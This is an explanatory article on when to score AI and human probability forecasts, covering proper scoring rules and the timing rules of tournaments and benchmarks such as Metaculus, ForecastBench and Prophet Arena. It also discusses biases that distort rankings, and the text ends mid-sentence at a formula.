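# Scoring AI forecasts and risk estimates at the moments when decisions depend on them

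## What does it mean to score a forecast at the moment of decision?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely its author thinks a future event is, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow or 0.05 for a war this year. Forecasters usually raise or lower the number as news arrives. A forecast path is the series of numbers that one forecaster gives for one question, from its opening to its resolution, when the answer becomes known and is recorded. A forecast's lead time is the time between the forecast and the event or resolution it concerns.

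Someone who has to act on a forecast can usually use only the one that stands when they must decide. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, mention a regional governor who must choose whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Suppose that the evacuation takes two days. The governor's decision point, the moment when she must choose, is then two days before landfall, and even a superb forecast on the final morning comes too late for an evacuation. Many forecasting tournaments nevertheless use a time-averaged score, the mean of a forecaster's scores over the whole period in which the question was open. A spot score instead uses only the forecast standing at one specified time, which could be the time when someone had to act.

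The choice of when to score a forecast matters more now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. The human forecasts in that comparison were last collected in 2024, but a live contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus produced a similar result. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone who picks a system from a leaderboard also accepts, knowingly or not, the leaderboard's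 rule about when accuracy counts. A developer that estimates the dangers of a new AI model has a related problem, because it must decide whether to release the model with the estimate it has that day.

### Scores that make honesty pay

The Brier score is one of the two most popular rules for scoring a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

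Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the rule because forecasters had learned to "hedge" by choosing forecasts that would do well under the verification system instead of reporting what they thought. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those used here.

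A scoring rule can easily reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Suppose she is asked for the chance that a fair die will show a six. Her honest answer, 1/6, would average a score of 0.72, while an answer of 0.05 would average 0.80.

The Brier score removes the temptation, and a line of algebra shows why. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the score she should expect is

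*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report does not affect the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise. For the die, reporting her belief gives an expected score of 0.1389, and reporting 0.05 gives 0.1525, which is worse. The scoring rule is therefore proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

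The other popular rule, the log score, is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better (Metaculus reverses the sign). In practice, the two rules differ most at extreme probabilities. A Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

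Calibration is narrower than a good score. It means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, for days on which it rained three times. Saying 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they separated likely rain from unlikely rain. Brier remarked that the most useful forecasts tend to be those near 0 or 1, provided that the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

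### One question, two forecasters

Suppose a forecasting question is open for 100 days, and the event then happens. Forecaster A gives the event a probability of 0.4 for the first 20 days and 0.9 for the other 80. Forecaster B gives it 0.7 throughout. On day 15, a reader of each forecast has to decide whether to take a precaution. Both readers have an action threshold of 0.5, meaning that, given how bad each kind of mistake would be for them, acting is the better choice once the probability is above 0.5.

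| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, days 1–20 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Forecast, days 21–100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Time-averaged Brier score | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Brier score on day 15 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Does the reader act on day 15? | No | Yes |

A's average is (20 × 0.36 + 80 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.080, so A has the better time-averaged score. But on day 15, when the decision was made, B's score was much better, and only B's reader took the precaution. The same reversal occurs with log scores, so squaring the errors doesn't cause it. The average log score favours A, 0.27 against 0.36, while the log score on day 15 favours B, 0.36 against 0.92.

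This example illustrates the arithmetic, but a single question can't show that B is the better forecaster. The evidence on day 15 may have supported a probability of 0.4, in which case A's forecast was exactly right and B was lucky. If the event had not happened, the day-15 scores would have been 0.16 for A and 0.49 for B, and A's reader would have made the better choice. Finding out whether A is habitually slow would require A's early forecasts on many questions.

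### Times, thresholds and questions

A "decision-weighted" score gives more weight to whatever decisions depend on, which may mean certain times, probability thresholds or questions. People who argue about such scores do not always mean the same one.

A time-averaged score gives each of the 100 days the same weight, a spot score puts all the weight on one day, and any set of weights in between is possible. Unequal weights need not reflect when decisions are made. In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) treat a good forecast as one that is both accurate and early. They argue that errors close to resolution are less excusable because more information is available by then, so they weight the error on day *t* by the square root of *t*. A day without a forecast counts as the worst possible error, which gives people a reason to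 start early. With those weights, A's score improves to 0.042 while B's stays at 0.090. For a reader who had to choose on day 15, this shifts weight the wrong way, toward later days. Schuler and colleagues weight by difficulty, which can peak at a different time from usefulness.

In some industries, institutional arrangements determine when a forecast is useful. Wind power providers sell most of their output a day ahead, so *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) treats one day as the most important lead time for them. Raeth and Ludwig compared a physics-based forecasting system from the European weather centre with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. At one day ahead, the machine-learning model was slightly worse on a standard accuracy score for wind speed, but its forecasts led to lower costs in a simulation of the providers' decision.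 The differences were small, and Raeth and Ludwig created the cost functions themselves because they could find no existing ones.

Whether a better score changes a decision also depends on the threshold for acting. B's better score on day 15 made a difference only because the threshold of 0.5 lay between the two forecasts. Both readers would have acted if the threshold had been 0.3, and neither would have if it had been 0.8. On day 25 A had the better score, 0.01 against 0.09, but A's forecast of 0.9 and B's of 0.7 led to the same choice at a threshold of 0.5.

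*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes an "elementary" score, which depends only on whether the forecast falls above or below a chosen threshold, and so only on the decision it leads to. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to do better by misreporting their beliefs, but it is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score when the threshold is 0.5. It suits a single user with a known threshold. When users have different thresholds, a score can average over them. Taggart (2021) shows how to do this for forecasts that give a single number, such as a temperature. Each score in his family is a weighted average, over users' decision thresholds, of what they lose by acting on the forecast instead of with hindsight, so the choice of weights determines how much each user's losses count.

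The weights can change which forecasting system scores better. Raeth and Ludwig simulated a frost-protection task in which a farmer chooses whether to pay to protect a crop. The two weather systems had similar overall accuracy on temperature. For hardy plants, which die only at low temperatures, the machine-learning model better predicted what the farmer's decisions would cost. Its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants, and changing the relative cost of the two possible mistakes had a similar effect.

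An average score over 200 questions weights them equally unless someone specifies otherwise, and the questions may have been chosen with little regard for anyone's decisions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions on forecasting platforms lean towards what competitive forecasters find interesting. Letting forecasters choose their questions adds a further bias. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when she knows the exact probability. If her current average is 0.09, for example, she should answer only where the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The uncertain questions she skips may be the ones a decision maker wants help with.

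For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views about the risks of AI. They then had people rate each question's value of information, which is the gain in expected outcome from choosing after learning the answer instead of before. Ratings like these could serve as question weights, although they are themselves judgments, here about an outcome as remote as human extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also describes a practical obstacle, a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on them.

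### What the score is for

Brier opened his 1950 paper with the already old complaint that the forecasts that score best may not be the most useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good, summarised by the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. Consistency is agreement with the forecaster's own best judgment, quality is agreement with what happened, and value is the benefit to somebody making a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. Palmer and Richardson quote Murphy as writing that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions.

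A score can also measure skill instead of value. A researcher who wants to know which forecaster is more skilled has good reason to use the entire path of forecasts. Keeping only day 15 discards 99 days of evidence, including A's jump to 0.9 on day 21, which may show a talent for revising that will be very useful on the next question.

An organiser who awards prizes is concerned instead with how people will behave once they know the rule. The rule must reward honest reporting and be set beforehand, and it should give people a reason to forecast before the last week. Metaculus treats each day of a question as if it were a separate question and warns that the score stays proper only if the days have equal weights, or at least weights fixed in advance. An organiser who decides after resolution which day was important breaks that condition.

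The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that deliberately overforecasting fog at an airport may be justified when a missed fog is very costly, and that squared-error scores penalize this heavily. With probability forecasts, it is better for the forecaster to report an honest probability, such as 0.2, and for the airport to act whenever the probability is at least 0.1. The airport's threshold then reflects the cost of a missed fog, and users with other costs can still rely on the same forecast.

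Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a perfect forecaster scores best in the long run under any proper score, but the ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on which proper score is used, even with unlimited data. Since all real forecasters are imperfect, evaluators have to choose a rule that fits their purpose rather than settle for any proper one.

On day 15, the decision maker wants to know how far to trust A's current forecast. To judge that, she needs to know how A's forecasts did about 85 days before resolution on many similar earlier questions, and especially how often they fell on the wrong side of her threshold. A's time-averaged scores on those questions are a poor guide because most of the days they cover came after the point at which she would have had to choose.

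## At what time do tournaments and AI benchmarks score a forecast?

Contests between human forecasters often use time-averaged scores, while tests of AI systems usually score a single forecast per question, made at a time the organisers fixed in advance. The organisers cite fairness, practicality or the need to prevent copying as reasons for their timing, and none chose a time because somebody had to make a decision then.

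### Averages over days

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, identified the first superforecasters during a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It calculated a Brier score for each day a forecaster had an active forecast, then averaged the daily scores. A forecast stayed active until its author replaced it, so someone who entered 0.7 on Monday and did nothing until Friday received the score for 0.7 on each day in between.

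This average ignores the days before a forecaster joined, which favours latecomers if questions become easier as their end approaches. Forecaster A in the earlier 100-day example, who moved from 0.4 to 0.9 on day 21, averaged 0.080. If A had stayed away until day 21, the average would have been 0.010. The mean daily Brier score reduces this advantage by filling each missing day with the group's score for that day. If the group scored 0.16 on each of the first 20 days, A's average after joining late would be (20 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.040. Waiting still helps A, but only because A's early forecasts were worse than the group's, so a forecaster who expects to beat the group has reason to start at once.

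Metaculus also averages scores over time, counting a forecaster's score as zero until her first forecast. Its FAQ gives the example of a question open for five days that resolves Yes. The scores use the site's Baseline scale, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
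| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster did not update her forecast on day 4, so her forecast from day 3 still counted. A spot score for the same forecasts could be −32 or +68, depending on the day it is taken. If she had skipped the first four days and entered 80% on the last, her time average would have been +14, but a spot score at the close would still have been +68.

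Metaculus ranks tournament participants by Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The average participant scores zero, so a day without a forecast has much the same effect as a filled day in the mean daily Brier score. Since March 2024, a participant's rank has depended on the sum of these scores, and prizes are proportional to the square of that sum, which is a further reason to start early and answer every question. Older tournaments created a similar incentive by multiplying a participant's result by her coverage, the share of the time a question was open during which she had a forecast standing.

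Early forecasts are a poor test of skill if people can copy them from the crowd. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median of all forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, and it is more accurate than most individuals. Many tournament questions begin with a hidden period, when nobody can see this prediction. Organisers can make coverage earned in that period count for half or all of a question's total coverage. By default, Metaculus takes spot scores when it reveals the Community Prediction, just before people can copy it.

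The spot scoring time can come long before a question resolves. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about how well AI would do in one of the site's own tournaments, opened on 23 June, closed on 23 August and resolved on 16 September. Its spot scoring time was 28 June, five days after it opened and 80 days before it resolved. Scoring at that time would suit a user who had to decide in late June, but the hidden period determined the date.

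### Single forecasts in tests of AI

In its bot tournaments, Metaculus scores the forecast that is standing when each question closes. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each, and the bots answered during the last 90 minutes. Both groups therefore had the same deadline, but a professional who answered on the first day and never updated would have been scored on an older forecast.

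Bots don't need to revise their forecasts in these tournaments. In Market Pulse, a smaller Metaculus contest that is also open to bots, they have to keep their forecasts up to date while each question is open.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, also has a common deadline. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ForecastBench* that the organisers draw up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline. Half of the questions in a round now come from datasets, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each of these, forecasters give separate probabilities for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters give one probability for each.

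A ForecastBench forecast's score can change every night, even though the forecast itself is fixed after the deadline. Until a market question resolves, the design that Karger and colleagues describe compares the forecast with the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If a system forecast 0.3 and the crowd now forecasts 0.5, the system's provisional score is 0.04. If the event then happens, the final score is 0.49. The design uses the crowd forecast as a stand-in for the outcome because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution nears.

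A third approach is to test models on past questions while hiding the outcomes. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Because a model could easily find the answers in later reports, *HINDCAST* allowed searches only in an archive of Reddit posts written before a cutoff. It also used models released before the test period, so that they could not have learned the answers in training.

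In Hindcast, the median gap between the cutoff and the market's close was 23 days. The stated cutoff is the day before each market closes, which would leave little time to act on a forecast, but the archive ends on 31 January 2026, and Ye and colleagues used that date for every market that closed later. They also tested two of the models with cutoffs at four points in each market's life, and accuracy barely changed. The questions are not typical, because Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which another language model had found strong evidence on Reddit by the closing date.

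Collecting one forecast per question has several practical advantages. A language model produces a forecast only when somebody runs it, so updating forecasts daily for hundreds of questions would require hundreds of runs a day for months. Skilled people are expensive, and Karger and colleagues gave them only 200 of the original 1,000 questions. A common deadline lets people and machines draw on the same news, and a short answering window leaves less time to game the test. In a replay, a fixed cutoff also keeps the model from seeing the outcome. However, one forecast per question can't show whether a system revises well when news arrives, which is important to anyone who will rely on it for weeks.

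| Contest | Forecast that counts | What determines the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | Every day with an active forecast | The forecaster's first forecast and the question's end |
| Metaculus, time average | Every moment from opening to scheduled close | The question's dates |
| Metaculus, default spot score | The one standing when the Community Prediction appears | The end of the hidden period |
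| Metaculus bot tournaments | The one standing at the close | A timetable with a new question every two hours |
| ForecastBench | The one submitted for the round's deadline | A two-week cycle and a preset list of horizons |
| Hindcast | The one made with posts from before the cutoff | The market's closing date or the end of the archive |

Some organisers do have decisions in mind. Metaculus has experienced writers who try to make its questions relevant to decisions, and it presents its AI benchmark as a guide to how far people can trust an AI that calls a risk improbable. That affects which questions it asks, but not when it scores the answers. Ye and colleagues argue that only the forecast a model would have made at a past date was ever useful, because a trader could have acted on it then. But traders can act on any day while a market is open, and the study's design does not single out the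 days when they had most at stake.

### Where AI and people stand

At the close of its questions in spring 2026, the best AI was almost level with the professionals at Metaculus. The comparison used the median forecasts of two teams for yes-or-no questions, and similar combinations for other types. One team was the ten professionals and the other was the ten bots that had scored best on questions the professionals didn't answer. For a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's head-to-head score is

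100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

The bot team averaged −1.25 over the 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 is roughly what the bots would get if they gave 69% to what happened and the professionals gave 70%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numeric ones, though there were few questions of each type.

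Wilson found that the summer gap of 0.26 points was not significantly smaller than the spring gap. Individual results changed more, as nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring but only four did in summer. The bot team's score also depended heavily on which bots were included, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The July 2026 parity result on ForecastBench compares forecasts that people made in one round in July 2024 with forecasts that AI systems made in many later rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, and the institute describes parity as likely. Cassi's system was also the first named system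 to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He considers it unsettled how far that success extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would follow if a given event happened.

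Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes how much the ForecastBench result means for its clients. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that those are disproportionately dataset questions and questions with the shortest horizons. It adds that the benchmark gives no credit for revising a forecast as information arrives. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the parity announcement, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and updated their forecasts little. It asks for a contest with continuous updating, several time horizons and topics nominated by decision makers.

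Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about horizons follows from the benchmark's own timetable. A new system appears on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, about ten days after its first submission, when only its 7-day forecasts can have come due. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from its first round have come due. The superforecasters' answers from July 2024, by contrast, had come due at every horizon up to a year. So when the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, it may partly have been comparing AI systems' 7-day forecasts with superforecasters' forecasts up to a year ahead.

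The benchmark's organisers correct for differences in question difficulty. For dataset questions, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a statistical model that estimates one effect for each question and one for each forecaster, so forecasters are penalised less for doing badly on hard questions. This works well if a good forecaster is about equally good at all lead times. If a system is excellent a week ahead and mediocre a year ahead, its single skill estimate will depend on which of its forecasts have come due. Giving equal weight to market and dataset questions keeps the more numerous dataset results from dominating the overall ranking, but it does not adjust for the mix of horizons within each type.

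### What copying the market price would score

On ForecastBench's market questions, a system can do respectably by copying the market's price, which is itself a probability forecast by traders. The organisers show this price to tournament entrants, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

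Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a pure copier would score. The benchmark adjusts a market score by subtracting the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts were due. It then converts the result to the Brier Index, a scale that, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains, leaves the rankings unchanged. In Dominus' notation, slightly simplified, the formula for market questions is

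index = 100 × (1 − √(*d* + *C*))

Here *d* is the average difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the market's, and *C* is the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. Higher index scores are better. Someone who submitted the market price from the due date would have *d* = 0 and an index of 72.26.

But entrants see a price ten days older than that, because the organisers record it when they draw up the questions. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the newer one, so copying the older price gives *d* = 0.0076 and an index of 70.93.

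| Forecast on market questions, 11 August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Copy of the price shown to entrants | 70.93 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Ten extra days of news in the price are worth 1.3 points, more than the one-point gap between the leading AI and the superforecasters, so timing can change which of two close forecasters scores better. Forecasters with the same deadline also need the same information, because a system that looks up the current price has an advantage over one that relies on its prompt.

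Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without that correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be judged separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. The evidence for the superforecasters is thin, however, because it comes from 57 resolved questions.

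Dominus describes 442 as the number who did worse than the price they were given, but the calculation uses the price from the due date. Some of the 442 may have beaten the older price but not the newer one, which reflected ten more days of news. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the newer price, and 204, about three quarters, scored no better than copying the older one.

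Access to the market price also accounts for much of what looks like skill. ForecastBench's organisers run some models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, these models typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher by simply repeating the price. These are basic models without search tools or other aids, so the result doesn't show how well Cassi's system would do without a market. But a good score on market questions is weak evidence of how well a system forecasts when there is no market. When there is one, decision makers can read the price themselves, so a forecasting system is useful to them only if it improves on that price.

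About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so many of the scored forecasts were on questions that traders considered nearly settled. A user whose action threshold was 50% would rarely have needed help with those questions. Dominus found that the average entrant did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. That average includes many weak systems, and the pattern was much flatter among the 90 entrants that matched or beat the market.

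Reports of standings on this benchmark should also give the date. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no forecasts since July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to *C*, which rose as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' average lead over the market was 0.0173 Brier points in both months.

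## Do rankings change between early and late forecasts?

Forecasts usually become more accurate as a question nears its end, because more information is available and events have ruled out some outcomes. This improvement doesn't by itself change which forecaster ranks higher. If one forecaster is better at every lead time, then with enough questions a time average, a score at the close and a score on day 15 will all favour that forecaster. A time average can mislead about which of two forecasters is better early only when their error curves cross, with one better early and the other better late.

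Suppose that the early period makes up a share *w* of a question's life. Forecaster A's Brier score is worse than B's by *e* during that period and better by *l* afterwards. A then has the better time-averaged score whenever

(1 − *w*) × *l* > *w* × *e*

If the early period is 20% of the total, A has the better average score when its late advantage is more than a quarter of its early disadvantage. In the earlier 100-day example, A was 0.27 worse for 20 days and 0.08 better for 80, and 0.08 is about 30% of 0.27. The shorter the early period, the smaller the late advantage that can hide an early weakness in the average.

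### Superforecasters and the public

The best-known evidence on how accurate people's early forecasts are comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, across all four years. The quoted sentence doesn't include error scores or the number of questions. Most of the tournament's questions were about events a month to a year away, so the 300-day figure must come from the longest ones. Kokotajlo also warns that the result may not hold for other subjects, since information about the weather goes out of date in days while information about the climate lasts for decades.

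Good Judgment's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) similarly compares superforecasters with users of GJ Open, the company's public forecasting site. It plots each group's average error against the number of days left until resolution. The superforecasters had significantly lower error at every lead time. Their error 30 days before resolution was about the same as the public's just before resolution. The public's error at 30 days was higher than the superforecasters' error on any day up to 300 days out.

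Good Judgment has an interest in this result, but the gap it reports is large. If the curves are right, they never cross, so a client choosing between the two groups would make the same choice at any scoring time. Individual superforecasters could still differ in when they forecast best, and the group average would not show this.

### What can distort an error curve

A curve of error against lead time may compare different questions at different points, because questions that were open only briefly have no forecasts at long lead times. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are hard and open for only 30 days, and her Brier score on them is 0.20 when they open. The other half are easy and open for 300 days, and her score on them improves from 0.05 when they open to 0.03 with 30 days left. Her average is 0.115 at 30 days but 0.05 at 300 days, where only the easy questions are included. She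 appears to forecast better at the longer lead time, even though her forecasts on the easy questions improved as the deadline approached.

The remedy is to follow the same questions through all the lead times. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) did this in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, with data from a later tournament sponsored by the same US intelligence research agency. Using only questions open for at least 12 weeks, they found that accuracy improved steadily over the final 12 weeks as resolution approached.

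Even when the same questions are followed over time, the date of resolution can depend on the answer. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves Yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline. Counting days back from resolution therefore uses information that no forecaster had.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days, at a constant daily risk. One forecaster always gives the correct probability for the days that remain, which is 30% at the start, 16% on day 50 and 3.5% on day 90. A second forecaster always gives double the correct probability. The table shows their expected Brier scores on many such questions.

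| When the forecasts are scored | Correct forecaster | Rival who doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before resolution | 0.186 | 0.121 |
| Day 50, if the question is still open | 0.137 | 0.163 |

Ten days before resolution, the exaggerated forecasts score much better. At that point, the questions that resolve No are all at day 90, with a correct probability of 3.5%. Every higher probability belongs to a question that is about to resolve Yes, so raising it improves the score. But a decision maker on day 40 can't know that the event will happen on day 50. When forecasts are compared on a fixed day, the correct forecaster scores better, as expected under a proper scoring rule. For questions with deadlines, measuring lead time from the opening date or back from the scheduled deadline is therefore safer.

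Good Judgment's curves show time as days before each question resolved. This could explain some of the superforecasters' lead if they tended to give higher probabilities than the public to events that then happened early, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in the white paper.

A related bias arises when a researcher collects data before all the deadlines have passed. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck an area where the forecast probability of one above 6.7 was less than 10%. Counting only the earthquakes that have already happened makes the forecasts look too low, because forecasts for places that stay quiet can't be scored until 2038.

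Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. The forecaster's predictions still looked too low whenever the data ended before the last deadline. Lehmann then examined 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events, collected in August 2024. Thirty-five of the events were scheduled to resolve after the collection date, and all 35 had already happened. Although they made up only 1.7% of the sample, including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast.

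The bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various events will happen by 2036, and 20 will eventually resolve Yes. One forecaster gives each event a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.6. If five of the events have happened by 2026 and a researcher scores only those, the second forecaster has the better score, 0.16 against 0.64. After all 100 questions have resolved, the first forecaster has the better score, 0.16 against 0.32. The problem is worst for tests of early accuracy, because the longest lead times come from questions with distant deadlines.

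Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled dates have passed, even if that means discarding some that have resolved. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record. The drawback is a long wait for evidence about long-range forecasts. Asking for probabilities at several dates avoids much of the wait, because forecasts for the early dates can be scored fairly while the later ones are still open. ForecastBench already does this with its dataset questions, which have eight dates.

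### AI models against a live market

In tests of AI, the clearest sign that rankings change between early and late forecasts comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 23 language models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each model received the current market prices and the same news, gathered by a single search system. The benchmark schedules several forecasts per event, each halfway between the previous forecast and the event's close.

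Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores for both the models and the market generally improved as resolution approached. Several leading models scored better than the market far from resolution, but the market overtook them near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on broad knowledge when news was scarce, while traders reacted faster to breaking news. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so traders can respond to the play as it happens.

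Slow reactions can't fully explain the models' late disadvantage, because each model saw the market price and could have tied with the market by repeating it. The models tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market, and this caution hurts their scores more near the end, when prices are closer to 0 or 100%. Suppose a model moves every price 15% of the way towards 50%. A price of 60% becomes 58.5%, which worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0002 if the original price was correct. A price of 97% becomes about 90%, which worsens it by 0.005, more than 20 times as much.

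The same tendency could have helped the models early. The market was less well calibrated overall than the five models that Yang and colleagues highlighted. If its early prices were too extreme, a model could have beaten them just by moving them towards 50%, without any more information about the event. The result would still be a better forecast for a decision maker than the market price, but she could make the same adjustment without an AI model.

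The overall scores don't show whether the ranking changes between early and late forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the five highlighted models, scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made in the last three hours because those forecasts mostly test access to live information. That is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but it also removes a period in which the market did especially well. The overall scores are nearly tied, but the better choice between a model and the market price may depend on how early someone has to decide.

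The timetable also affects what any average over the forecasts would measure. An event first forecast 16 days before its close is forecast again at 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, and then at 12 and 6 hours. Counting each forecast equally would give the last two days four sevenths of the weight, while averaging over time would give them one eighth.

Sports made up 76% of the events and politics only 7%, so the result may not extend to other mixes of events. Events that close soon after they enter the benchmark contribute only to the short lead times, so the curve may partly reflect a changing mix of events. Comparing each model with the market at the same moment reduces this problem, since both face the same events, but models may do better against the market on some kinds of event than on others. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may react to news more quickly or follow near-certain prices more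 closely. Either change would move the point at which the market overtakes them.

### A day's difference in economic forecasts

Official economic statistics avoid some of these difficulties because agencies publish them on scheduled dates whatever the figures show. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Estimates like these, which cover a current or just-completed period, are called nowcasts.

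Their LiveMacro Score compares each agent with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. It converts the gap between an agent's nowcast and the survey median into a predicted movement in US stock futures, using the market's past reactions to surprises in that indicator. It then compares the prediction with the actual movement from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after. The formula is

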